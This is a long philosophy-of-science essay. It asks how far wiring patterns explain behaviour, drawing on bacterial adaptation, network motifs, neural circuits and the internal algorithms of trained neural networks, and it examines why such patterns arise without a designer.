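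Training is itself a feedback process. The weights affect the answers, the answers determine the error, and the training program uses the error to change the weights. The feedback is negative when the change reduces the error. If each step changes the weights too much, the error can swing back and forth or grow, as it does with an overly strong governor. Geiping and colleagues cut their maximum step size tenfold for the successful run, though they also changed other things.

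The training loop no longer exists once training stops, so the finished network's wrong answers have no effect on its weights. Similarly, a factory worker may adjust a valve repeatedly by checking a gauge, but the gauge isn't part of the finished valve. The training loop is part of the network's causal history, so a network without closed paths is still feedforward even though feedback shaped it.

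A chatbot can do better after a user corrects it without any change to its weights. The correction becomes part of its input, and the same weights produce a different answer. If the weights do keep changing during use, then, as with a cell's enzymes, we can treat them as fixed when explaining a single answer, but not when explaining improvement over a month. The circuit that holds a goldfish's eyes still is a biological example, if visual errors keep retuning it throughout the animal's life.

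Developers may also train a new model on text that an older one generated. If each version has its own node in the graph, influence runs only from older models to newer ones. The graph has a cycle only if we merge all the versions into one node.

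## How much a pattern explains by itself

The wiring alone can't explain why five of the six toggle switches held their state, because the sixth had the same wiring and reverted. But the five contained different proteins, so a list of their parts doesn't explain it either.

### The case for leaving details out

Levy and Bechtel argued in 2013 that an abstract description of the wiring can explain a behaviour better than a detailed one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

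1. A detail belongs in an explanation only if changing it would change the behaviour.
2. Some behaviours depend on the pattern of connections, the signs and a few rates, and would survive a change in almost anything else.
3. A detailed account of such a behaviour mixes these facts with others that make no difference, so the abstract account is better.

In research on motifs, for example, a feedforward loop that needs both inputs filters out short signals, regardless of which proteins it contains or which sugar they respond to.

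Leaving out details can make a claim more informative. The claim that every circuit wired this way ignores short signals implies that the arabinose circuit ignores them, but the claim about the arabinose circuit does not imply the general one. The general claim is also riskier, because it is false if any of the omitted details matters.

Machamer and colleagues had treated abstract descriptions differently. They call DNA → RNA → protein a *schema*, a shortened description that biologists can fill in with known parts and activities. A schema becomes an explanation when someone applies it to a particular case. If we know the order of bases in one stretch of DNA, for example, we can use the schema to predict the order of amino acids in the protein. They also want a complete description to make every step intelligible. On this view, a pattern alone is an incomplete explanation.

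Being abstract is different from being general, so removing details from a description doesn't guarantee that it will cover more systems. For example, the schema RNA → protein, which some viruses follow, contains no more detail than the usual DNA → RNA → protein but applies to far fewer cases.

Critics took passages like these to mean that more detail always makes a mechanistic explanation better. Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that mechanists had never held this. In their view, a complete explanation needs only the details relevant to the phenomenon, so omitting an irrelevant detail doesn't make a model less complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports a weaker defence from Craver, that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and scientists have good practical reasons to shorten it. Unlike the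 first defence, this one implies that the longer explanation is still the better one, which Levy and Bechtel deny.

The reply about relevance is the stronger of the two. Machamer and colleagues (2000) support it when they say that researchers in each field stop at the level they find unproblematic, and that describing lower levels would be irrelevant to their interests. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, likewise hold that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation doesn't need maximal detail. Once both sides accept relevance as the standard, little of the general dispute is left. They can still disagree about which details make a difference to a particular behaviour, but experiments and models can settle that.

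### Bacteria that adapt exactly

*Strategies of Explanatory Abstraction in Molecular Systems Biology* (Jones 2018) compares three explanations of one behaviour. *E. coli* swims straight for about a second, tumbles for a tenth of a second, and sets off in a random new direction. If an attractant such as the amino acid serine is mixed evenly into the water, the bacteria tumble less often at first, then return to exactly their earlier frequency even though the attractant is still there. Uri Alon and colleagues found that the return remains exact when the cell has between half and 50 times its usual amount of the protein CheR.

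The attractant acts by making a signalling complex on the cell less active, and less activity means fewer tumbles. The complex also carries small chemical tags, methyl groups, which make it more active. CheR keeps adding them, while activity promotes their removal:

attractant ⊣ activity → tumbling

activity ⊣ methyl groups → activity

The second line is a negative feedback loop. Most negative loops reduce an error without removing it, so the arrows and signs don't explain why the return is exact. A detailed model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997 does. It assumes that CheR works at a constant rate and that only active complexes lose methyl groups. In a much simplified version, let *a* be the activity, *m* the number of methyl groups and *L* the effect of the attractant:

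*a* = *m* − *L*

rate of change of *m* = *R* − *Ba*

The number of methyl groups stops changing only when *a* = *R*/*B*, so the resting activity does not depend on *L*. If *R* = 2, *B* = 1 and *L* = 1, the activity settles at 2 and *m* at 3. When *L* then rises to 2, the activity drops to 1, and methyl groups accumulate until *m* is 4 and the activity is 2 again. Doubling *R*, which corresponds to more CheR, doubles the resting activity, but the activity still returns exactly to its resting level when *L* changes. Real bacteria with more CheR also tumble more often.

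Now suppose that the complexes also lose some methyl groups whether or not they are active:

rate of change of *m* = *R* − *Ba* − 0.5*m*

The activity is now 1 when *L* = 1. When *L* rises to 2, the activity drops to 0 and recovers only to 0.67, so in Maxwell's terms only the first version is a governor. The loop has the same arrows and signs as before, unless one draws an arrow for a substance's own decay, which biologists usually don't.

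The other two explanations are more abstract. One starts from a computer search for the smallest wiring patterns that can adapt exactly. According to Jones, the search found three, each with three nodes and at most three links, and the bacterium's network reduces to one of them. This reduction merges several proteins into a single node, described by its role as a "buffer" for the node that receives the signal. The other explanation uses a theorem from control engineering, which states the equation that any system must satisfy to adapt exactly.

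Jones leaves open whether all three really explain, but points out that the wiring explanation relies on mathematical results from the detailed model. The version with the extra loss of methyl groups shows why this is necessary, since someone must establish that the pattern adapts exactly with suitable rates before anyone can cite it as the reason for exact adaptation.

Levy and Bechtel's thesis fits this case well if we count the rule for removing methyl groups as part of the pattern. The amount of CheR can vary a hundredfold without affecting the exactness of the return, so a model that specified the amount would not explain the exactness any better. But the amount does affect how long the return takes, so the same detail can be irrelevant to one behaviour of a cell and essential to another.

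### Whether to call a pattern a mechanism

Some philosophers and neuroscientists accept that wiring patterns explain but would rather not call them mechanisms. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, find three uses of the word in the field:

- The narrow use is the one Ross relied on to separate pathways from mechanisms, with small parts that physically act on one another. The opening of an ion channel is a typical example.
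- In the broad use, nearly any causal system is a mechanism, including "circuit mechanisms" and "network mechanisms".
- In the non-causal use, the word covers mathematical facts about a network, or brain activity that merely accompanies a mental state.

Ross and Bassett see the most advantages in the narrow use. People tend to assume it by default, its history goes back to the seventeenth century, and it conveys something specific, unlike the broad use. They also reject keeping all three meanings, because they conflict. Their proposal doesn't give wiring patterns a lower status, since they say explicitly that abstract, large-scale causal systems can explain too and that no scale of detail has priority.

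Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, argue instead for a wider notion of mechanism. One of their reasons also bears on how much a wiring diagram can show. In the daily clock of certain bacteria, a protein called KaiA attaches to another, KaiC, and promotes the addition of phosphate groups to it. Later KaiB attaches to KaiC and KaiA moves over to KaiB, after which KaiC loses the phosphates. Different parts therefore interact at different stages, and biologists often draw a separate diagram for each stage. A single causal graph could cover both stages, but only if it included a rule for how KaiA's effect on KaiC depends on KaiB.

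Levy and Bechtel also point out that the amount of a substance often matters more than its structure. Sodium and potassium ions are always present on both sides of a nerve cell's membrane, and the difference in their concentrations drives the nerve impulse. This fits awkwardly with the narrow use, in which the physical details of individual parts provide most of the explanation.

Whether something is called a mechanism has practical consequences. The US National Institute of Mental Health accepts only "mechanistic" clinical trials under some of its grant programmes, and the journal *Annals of Neurology* rarely publishes case reports unless they identify a new mechanism. Ross and Bassett describe authors and reviewers arguing over whether a paper offers "mechanistic insight" when they mean different things by it. A reviewer who uses the term narrowly can reject a study of wiring for lacking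 molecular detail that wasn't needed to answer the study's question. Authors also have an incentive to call almost anything a mechanism.

The Transmitter's *What are mechanisms?* calls "mechanism" a "suitcase-like" word, Marvin Minsky's phrase for a word that holds many different meanings. It proposes that researchers and funders state which meaning they intend, that terms such as "causal circuit" get equal status, and that the field unpack the concept. The first proposal seems the easiest to follow and would prevent most of the harm. Using "mechanism" only in its narrow, "lower-level" sense would still leave some confusion, because "lower-level" has no fixed meaning. A single neuron is a small part to someone who studies brain regions and a large system to someone who studies ion channels.

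On the minimal definition of a mechanism, a wiring pattern describes how a mechanism's components are organised, so it is neither a mechanism nor an alternative to one. This does not settle whether a pattern explains anything.

### One wiring, several behaviours

Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, tested how far a pattern fixes behaviour. They chose the *bi-fan*, in which two regulators each control the same two targets:

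X → Z, X → W

Y → Z, Y → W

The bi-fan was the most common motif in the gene networks of both *E. coli* and yeast, by one count that allowed for physical distance. Each of its four arrows can have either of two signs, and each of its two targets may need both inputs or only one, so the graph has at least 2⁴ × 2² = 64 labelled versions.

Ingram and colleagues modelled five versions, most of them based on sign patterns from yeast, with about 30 equations each. They gave each model steady inputs and then hour-long pulses, and found no characteristic behaviour. With steady inputs, one version passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. In another, W switched on only if both inputs were on. In a third, with the same arrows and signs, either input was enough, so X alone switched W on.

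The conclusion in the title is right about bare arrows, but it is weaker as evidence against Levy and Bechtel because the simulations with steady inputs all used the same rate constants. Their outputs differed because of the signs and the rule for combining inputs at each target. Someone who knew both could have predicted which outputs would switch on, even without the rates. For the pulses, however, the size and timing of the response did depend on the rates.

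Rates alone can also change what kind of behaviour a pattern produces. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, simulated two neurons that inhibit each other, as in the circuit that times a leech's heartbeat. They varied the strengths of eight synaptic and intrinsic electrical currents in every combination, which gave 10,321,920 versions of the pair with identical arrows and signs. They sorted the results into ten groups, including silent pairs, steadily spiking pairs and pairs in which the two neurons behaved differently. Nobody could predict a pair's group from a diagram of mutual inhibition alone.

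Some predictions follow from the arrows alone. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* (2005) scores patterns by how reliably they return to a steady state after a small disturbance, whatever the strengths of their connections. Every feedforward pattern gets the maximum score of 1, because if each component settles when its inputs are steady, the first component settles, then those that depend only on it, and so on to the last. The signs and strengths of the connections affect where the components settle but can't make them oscillate or grow without limit. A ring of three components scores low because it has no first component to start from.

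Like Thomas's rules about loops, this result uses wiring to rule out certain behaviours, in this case for a feedforward system with steady inputs. We need to know more than the wiring to determine which of the remaining behaviours to expect.

### One rhythm, many settings

The opposite test is to hold the behaviour fixed and see how much the underlying numbers can vary. The standard case is a small circuit in crabs and lobsters that drives the pylorus, part of the stomach. Its neurons fire in bursts, in a fixed, repeating order. Models usually reduce it to three cells connected by seven inhibitory synapses.

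In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit. The wiring and signs were always the same, but the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells varied. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals. The settings of these versions differed widely, even between some with nearly indistinguishable rhythms.

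Later modelling work also supports the finding that similar rhythms arise from vastly different settings. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which searched for suitable values of 31 parameters, starts from this finding. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) collected simulated circuits whose cells all started and stopped firing in the same order. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters still took values across more than 94% of the range allowed.

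These seven parameters may still matter, because a parameter can vary freely across a collection of circuits and yet matter in each of them. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two strengths is between 11 and 13. Strengths of 2 and 6 work, as do 6 and 2, or 1 and 12, so each strength can vary a great deal if the other compensates. But averaging the first two circuits gives strengths of 4 and 4, whose product is 16, and the resulting circuit fails. A working circuit also soon fails if only one strength changes.

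The pyloric models therefore support one half of Levy and Bechtel's thesis. An explanation of the rhythm can leave out the strength of each synapse, because no particular value is necessary, but it has to specify which combinations work, since about 98% of the versions with the right wiring and signs fell outside the biological range.

A circuit's behaviour may depend more on the properties of its parts than on the strengths of the connections between them. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that a model of the circuit tolerated changes in its synapses better than changes in the cells' own electrical currents. A wiring diagram shows where the synapses are but reduces each cell to a dot, so it leaves out the properties to which this rhythm is more sensitive.

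### Two ways to add on a clock face

Trained networks can also produce the same behaviour in different ways, and we can describe the difference exactly because we can read every weight. In the best-known case, from 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. This is like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 6 gives 4.

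The networks place each number *a* on a circle at an angle *wa*, where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. Some then add the angles, using products of the coordinates:

cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))

Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. In their Pizza algorithm, the network instead averages the two points to get their midpoint. On a 12-hour face, the midpoints for 1 + 3 and 0 + 4 both lie in the direction of 2 o'clock. The midpoint for 6 + 10, which also gives 4, lies in the direction of 8 o'clock. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

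The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It is 0.87 of the radius for 1 + 3 but 0.5 for 0 + 4. For 5 + 11 the points are exactly opposite, so the midpoint is the centre and gives no information. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks solve this by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

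Both algorithms have the same coarse graph, in which two inputs each produce a point and the points combine to give an answer. They differ in the rule of combination, as the versions of the bi-fan did. Both can answer every question correctly, but they can be told apart by how strongly the network favours the right answer, which in the Pizza algorithm depends on the difference between the two numbers. Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design, including how freely its attention could vary, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

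Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disputed this in 2025. They grouped all the neurons that work on the same circle, studied each group as one unit, and concluded that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm. So part of the disagreement is about which components to choose. The contrast between multiplying and averaging concerns single steps and may well disappear when we describe a whole group of neurons by what it achieves.

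### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even within one trained network, the evidence may fit more than one circuit. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One task was *exclusive or*, in which the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. In one network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways on average.

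Suppose a neuron with two inputs has an activity of 0 when both are off, 0.5 when one is on, and 1 when both are on. If we count any activity above 0.25 as "on", the neuron computes whether at least one input is on. If we set the threshold at 0.75, it computes whether both are on. The two readings lead to different accounts of what the rest of the network must be doing.

Further interventions can narrow the choice. If the neuron signals "at least one", raising its activity from 0.5 to 1 should make no difference to the next layer. If it signals "both", raising it from 0 to 0.5 should make no difference. If both changes matter, neither reading is right, and the neuron is counting. But interventions don't always leave only one reading. Méloux and colleagues also started from candidate algorithms and used interventions to look for them in the network. They found that several algorithms could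 fit the same network and that one algorithm could fit it in several places.

They don't conclude that such explanations are worthless. Several may be good enough if an explanation only has to predict what the network will do and how to change it, but researchers need stricter tests if understanding requires a single right answer. Accepting several explanations is reasonable as long as they give the same predictions in the cases we care about. Two circuits that match on every ordinary input may still give different predictions for what happens when we ablate a neuron or give the network an unusual input, and someone who wants to predict those results has to choose between them.

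It is unclear how far the result extends to large models. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. A language model can receive far more inputs, but it also contains far more possible circuits. Circuits that seem to be rival explanations may also be overlapping parts of one larger circuit, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, in which case each is incomplete rather than wrong.

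### What must accompany the arrows

Before a pattern supports a prediction, we have to state several things besides the arrows. The bacterium that adapts exactly shows what each one adds:

| What we state | What we can then predict |
|---|---|
| Components and arrows | The attractant can affect tumbling, and part of the effect can return through the methyl groups |
| Signs | The returning effect opposes the original change |
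| Rule of combination: methyl groups arrive at a constant rate, and only active complexes lose them | If the activity settles, it settles at exactly its old level |
| Rates | How active the complex is at rest, and how long the return takes |
| Range of inputs | How much attractant the cell can adapt to |

How far down the table we need to go depends on the question. We don't need the rates to predict that a dose of serine within the range will have no lasting effect on tumbling, but we do need them to predict how a bacterium will behave ten seconds after the dose.

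We need to check the components most carefully when we apply a pattern to a new system. Another cell may have a negative feedback loop with the same diagram, but it will adapt exactly only if something in the loop accumulates corrections as the methyl groups do.

The range of inputs is the easiest to forget, because a model can work perfectly until the inputs go outside that range. In the simplified model, the number of methyl groups at rest is *L* + 2, but a real complex has room for only a limited number. If it had room for six, the activity would return to 2 for any *L* up to 4. At *L* = 5 it would need a seventh, so the activity would recover only to 1, and the bacterium would tumble too rarely for as long as the attractant remained.

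## Why the same patterns appear without a designer

James Watt put a governor on his steam engine because he wanted a steady speed. Nobody gave *E. coli* the feedback loop that restores its tumbling rate, and nobody wrote the induction circuit into a language model. Four explanations of why such patterns recur anyway are worth separating, because they predict different things:

- evolution or training kept the pattern for what it does, in which case it should be missing where that effect is useless;
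- the pattern is a by-product of how networks grow, in which case it should also turn up where it does nothing useful, and should change with the rules of growth;
- the materials or the architecture force it, in which case every system of the same make should have it, whatever its job;
- the researchers' method produces it, in which case they should find it in random networks too.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. For example, a copying error may create a feedforward loop, and selection may then preserve it because the loop filters out brief signals.

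### The dispute over selection

Uri Alon, whose laboratory published the motif counts of 2002, thinks that natural selection made the motifs common. Arrows in a gene network are easily lost, because changing one or two letters of DNA can stop a protein from attaching to the gene it controls. Mutation should therefore break up any pattern that doesn't help the cell. If a pattern is still much more common than chance would make it, and experiments show that it does something useful, selection has probably preserved it. In support of this view, Gavin Conant and Andreas Wagner reported in 2003 that most of the recurring gene circuits in *E. coli* and yeast evolved independently rather than as copies of one ancestral circuit.

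A pattern can be "more common than chance" even if nothing selected it, because the result depends on how the random networks used for comparison are made. In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) placed 900 nodes on a square grid and connected them at random, with closer nodes more likely to be connected. They compared this network with 2,000 shuffled versions, much as Milo and colleagues had done for the worm *C. elegans*, and feedforward loops and bi-fans came out as motifs. Three nodes that are all close together often form a triangle, and shuffling breaks up many of these triangles because it ignores distance. Real neurons also connect mostly to their neighbours.

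Alon's group replied that distance alone should produce three feedforward loops for every cycle. Each of the three arrows in a triangle can point either way, which gives eight arrangements, six of them feedforward loops and two of them cycles. Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, show that this ratio holds for any number of dimensions and any way in which connections thin out with distance. The worm has about 22 feedforward loops per cycle. A preferred direction of signalling, such as from sense organs to muscles, would also make cycles rare, but they conclude that even geometric models with such a bias do not fully capture the motifs of many real networks. These results count against distance as the whole explanation, but they don't establish selection, because other processes could also produce the excess of feedforward loops.

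The choice of random comparison still matters. Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026), in *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, kept all the worm's connections in place and asked which combinations of excitation and inhibition are unusually common. When they shuffled the neurons' chemical transmitters, 49 signed patterns of three neurons stood out. When they shuffled the signs of individual connections instead, the number rose to 179, and two patterns went from unusually common to unusually rare. The first shuffle is more realistic because it takes account of which receptors each neuron has. Both methods found an excess of negative feedback loops and of two types of incoherent feedforward loop, which makes these results more believable. The excess of purely excitatory feedforward loops was less secure, because it shrank considerably when the team flipped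 a tenth of the signs to allow for errors in the data.

Another objection concerns Alon's claim that useless arrows disappear. In *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007), Michael Lynch argues that biologists explain far too much by adaptation and neglect forces such as mutation and *genetic drift*, the random rise and fall of gene variants. Drift is strongest in small populations. Suppose that a mutation improves reproduction by a small fraction *s* in a population of *N* animals. By a standard formula, it spreads to the whole population more often than a neutral mutation by a factor of

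4*Ns*/(1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

With an advantage of one in a million and 10,000 animals, the factor is 1.02, so selection hardly helps. With ten million animals, the factor is 40.

Where selection is this weak, an arrow's presence depends mainly on how fast mutation creates and destroys it. If mutation destroys existing arrows three times as fast as it creates missing ones, about a quarter of all possible arrows will exist at any time, useful or not. But if arrows come and go independently, feedforward loops should be no more common than in random networks. Drift can explain why useless arrows persist, but explaining an excess of one pattern requires a process that creates arrows in groups. Lynch's argument is also weaker for *E. coli* than for animals, because bacterial populations are so large.

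### Patterns from copying

Gene duplication creates arrows in groups, because a copied gene starts with the same connections as the original. Take a single arrow, X → Z. If a cell duplicates X and later Z, both copies of X control both copies of Z, which is a bi-fan. Or suppose that X controls Z and also its own activity. After a duplication, X and its copy X′ control each other as well as Z. If a mutation then removes the arrow from X′ to X, the rest includes a feedforward loop:

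X → X′ → Z

X → Z

No step in either story requires the result to be useful. The loop also does not descend from an earlier loop, so Conant and Wagner's finding does not rule out this route.

In *Evolving complexity*, Solé and Valverde (2019) grow whole networks in this way. At each step, their model copies a random node, deletes each of the copy's links with some probability, and occasionally adds a new link. The model reproduces the frequencies of small patterns in human and yeast protein networks, and even produces modules. Solé and Valverde regard such patterns as *spandrels*, a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin took from architecture. A spandrel is the space left over between two arches. Its definite shape is a by-product of the arches and can reveal how the builder made them.

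Solé and Valverde find similar patterns in software, where an arrow means that one file depends on another. In large projects, programmers often copy working code and edit it. A model of this copying and editing fits the software's structure without any information about what the programs do. So even a product with designers can contain patterns that nobody designed.

The by-product account has weaknesses too. The protein model gives realistic networks only if each copy loses about half its links. If copies lose far fewer, the network becomes densely tangled, and if they lose far more, it falls apart. Something has to keep real networks near this value, possibly selection. The links in the protein data also have no direction, so a feedforward loop looks the same as a cycle of three. Simulations of directed gene networks partly fill this gap. In *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*,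 Brigandt, Green and O'Malley cite work from 2006 in which feedforward loops arose as a side effect of duplication, deletion and recombination.

These models show that an excess of a pattern is not enough to prove selection, though selection may still have affected which of the accidental loops survived. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* likewise treats modules in the protein map as a possible by-product, but accepts that cells do divide their functions among groups of parts. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggest that a better test is to check whether distantly related organisms tend to use the same motif for the same task, a match that duplication alone would give no reason to expect.

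*The Epistemology of Causal Selection* uses motifs as a case study to argue that knowing a system's present causal structure is sometimes not enough, and that we may also need to know what produced it. This is right for explaining why a loop is there, but not for explaining how it works.

### Goals that change

Selection can also produce a pattern indirectly. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of electronic circuits built from simple logic gates. One goal was to switch the output on if exactly one of inputs *x* and *y* was on *and* exactly one of inputs *z* and *w* was on. The other goal replaced that "and" with "or". When the goal stayed the same, evolution typically produced circuits that worked but did not divide into parts.

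When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits developed separate modules for the two comparisons and a third that combined their results. The circuits could then adapt to each switch with a few changes to the third module. The evolved networks also contained motifs. Selection rewarded only success at the current goal, not modules or motifs.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later studied the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. A small example of our own shows how it can work. Let each of two outputs be a weighted sum of two inputs:

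*y*₁ = *ax*₁ + *bx*₂  and  *y*₂ = *cx*₁ + *dx*₂

The first goal is to turn inputs of 1 and 1 into outputs of 1 and 1. Setting all four weights to ½ achieves this, as do countless other mixtures. The second goal is to turn 1 and −1 into 1 and −1, but weights of ½ give 0 and 0. The smallest change that fixes this sets *a* and *d* to 1 and *b* and *c* to 0, which splits the system into two separate routes. These weights also meet the first goal, so they don't have to change when the goal switches back.

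Alternating between the goals is not essential in this example, because a system that had to meet both at once would end up with the same weights. Alternation was necessary for the logic circuits because "and" and "or" give different outputs for some of the same inputs.

It isn't clear how often natural environments change in such a convenient way. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites faced alternating targets, and modularity did not increase under any of the settings tried, nor in a version that involved only half of the relevant genes. Changing goals alone are therefore not enough to produce modularity.

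They are not necessary either. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) simulated evolution with a fixed task and a penalty for connections. The resulting networks were significantly more modular than those selected only for performance, and they also adapted better to new tasks. This seems the more widely applicable explanation for brains, since every nerve fibre takes up space and uses energy. Selection favours less wiring, and modules are a side effect, so the case falls between the first two explanations.

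### Design principles without adaptation

Biologists often speak of "design" even when they have no view about how a feature evolved. Green, Levy and Bechtel defend this practice in *Design sans adaptation* (2015). They cite the biologist George Lauder, who defines design as the organisation of a structure in relation to a hypothesised function. An adaptation, by contrast, must have arisen by natural selection. Biologists can therefore ask how well an arrangement suits a task without claiming that it evolved for that task.

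One of their cases is the growth of crypts, small pits in the lining of the intestine. In 2012, Shalev Itzkovitz and colleagues asked how a crypt could reach its mature size as quickly as possible. Suppose that a crypt starts with one stem cell and needs 8 stem cells and 24 other cells, and that only stem cells divide. If every stem cell first divides into two stem cells, there are 8 after three rounds. If each then produces one other cell per round, the crypt is complete after six rounds. If the first stem cell instead spends the first three rounds making other cells, it produces only three of them, and the crypt needs nine rounds in total. The fastest way is to make stem cells first and then switch abruptly to making other cells, and the team found evidence of such a switch in mice.

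The calculation explains why the switch is good for speed, but it does not show that selection for speed produced the switch. Green and colleagues note that the crypt researchers neither tested any evolutionary hypothesis nor proposed ways to test one.

Design principles can also explain why a pattern recurs by showing that few others could do the same task. Brigandt and colleagues give the example of exact adaptation. In linear systems at least, this requires *integral feedback*, the engineers' name for a loop that accumulates corrections, as the methyl groups do in *E. coli*. It therefore makes sense to look for the same principle in the regulation of calcium in mammals and of internal pressure in yeast, though the parts are quite different. The theorem explains why anything that adapts exactly, whatever its history, is likely to share this feature, but not why these organisms adapt exactly.

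### Functions that nobody intended

Philosophers have two main accounts of what it means for a part to have a function when nobody designed it. On the *selected-effects* account, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Hearts are for pumping rather than thumping because pumping helped earlier animals survive and thumping did not. On Robert Cummins's *causal-role* account from 1975, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole that we want to explain, regardless of the part's history.

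The first account handles breakdowns well, since a stopped heart still has the function of pumping. The second suits mechanistic explanation better, because experiments on the present system can establish a causal role. It also allows a by-product to have a function. A feedforward loop that arose by accident and now filters out brief signals already has a causal role, but it has no selected function until selection has preserved it for that effect.

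Both accounts can apply to a trained network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so a part may be there because it improved earlier predictions. The accounts differ on GPT-2 small's copy-suppression head, which helps on ordinary text but lowers the score of the right name in the indirect-object sentences. Its causal role on those sentences is to make the answer worse. If training strengthened the head for its effect on ordinary text, then on the selected-effects account it is still performing its function on those sentences, even though the result is harmful. The head's average benefit makes this history likely, but only the record of training could confirm it.

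### How training differs from evolution and engineering

| | Engineering | Evolution | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The engineer's plan | None, though some variants leave more offspring | An explicit measure of error |
| Source of changes | Foresight and trial | Mutation, including duplication | Small steps that reduce the error |
| Number of parts | The engineer can add some | Can grow by copying | Usually fixed |
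| Repeatable | Often | Rarely | Yes, with new random starting weights |

Each training step changes a weight *w* according to

new *w* = *w* − *η* × slope

where *η* is the step size and the slope is how fast the error rises as *w* increases. Nothing in this rule copies a component, so the duplication account does not carry over to ordinary training. The architecture does supply many heads of the same type from the start, which may help to explain why networks have so many substitutes. Training also has by-products of its own. A weight that never affects the error has a slope of zero, so it keeps its random starting value unless the program shrinks all weights as a matter of course.

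Researchers can watch a circuit form by saving copies of a network throughout training. Olsson and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that, in models with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, after the models had read a few billion tokens. During the same short period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and their loss curves showed a bump.

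A series may form abruptly because neither half is much use without the other. Take two weights in series, *a* and *b*, so that the output is *ab* times the input, and let the correct value of *ab* be 1. With an error of ½(1 − *ab*)², very small steps make the weights grow as follows:

rate of change of *a* = *b*(1 − *ab*)

rate of change of *b* = *a*(1 − *ab*)

If both weights start at 0.001, each grows very slowly at first because the other is small. Their product takes 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1, but only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. A single weight that starts at zero would reach 0.9 in 2.3 units. Real attention heads are far more complicated, and a previous-token head may be useful for other things, so this is probably only part of the reason.

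Once a circuit has formed, its components may still change. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of the Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Similar types of head appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. On the indirect-object task, particular heads started or stopped moving names as training went on, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. A description of the algorithm's stages would therefore have stayed accurate, even though a list of the heads involved would soon have been out of date.

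This resembles a cell keeping a pathway running while it replaces the enzymes. It also suggests that the training objective selects for the algorithm more than for any particular head. But the Pythia models share a basic architecture and read the same text in the same order, so we can't tell from their similarity which of these is responsible.

### Separating the four explanations

For trained networks, four controls can do much of this work:

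| Control | Kept for its effect | By-product of training | Forced by the architecture | Produced by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Absent | Absent, unless left over from the starting weights | Present | Present |
| Different architecture, same objective | Often present in some form | May change | Changes or disappears | Present |
| Different objective, same architecture | Absent if useless there | May remain | Present | Present |
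| Repeated runs | Present in most | May vary with the starting weights | Always present | Always present |

The last column is for the case where the method would find the pattern almost anywhere. Researchers test interpretability methods on networks with random weights because of this possibility. Changing the architecture can separate the last two explanations, but testing an untrained network alone can't, because both predict that the pattern is already there.

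Models from repeated training runs can look similar at one level of description and different at another. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that just 1 to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. That percentage would be a misleading measure of how much the models have in common, because different neurons can carry out the same algorithm. Models that perform equally well may also use different algorithms. The looped models in the 2026 study of recurrence were equally accurate on problems of familiar length, but not on problems of other lengths.

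Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret because families differ in many ways at once, but they can still rule out some explanations. For example, all seven families that Patrawala and colleagues studied have a residual stream, but layers undo part of the previous layer's work in only five, so a residual stream is not sufficient to produce this pattern.

Induction heads have come closest to passing all four controls. We would not expect a network with random weights to attend to the token after an earlier match, so they pass the untrained control. For the repeated-runs control, the heads appeared in many models with at least two layers, although these models differed in more than their starting weights.

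The evidence on objectives is indirect. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers to predict labels in sequences of labelled images, changing the data but not the architecture or the task. The models learned to copy a label from earlier in the sequence when images of the same kind came in clusters, but memorised the labels in their weights when the images were spread evenly. The ability to copy from context therefore depended on how useful it was during training. The study did not look for induction heads, so it supports the first explanation but does not prove it for the circuit.

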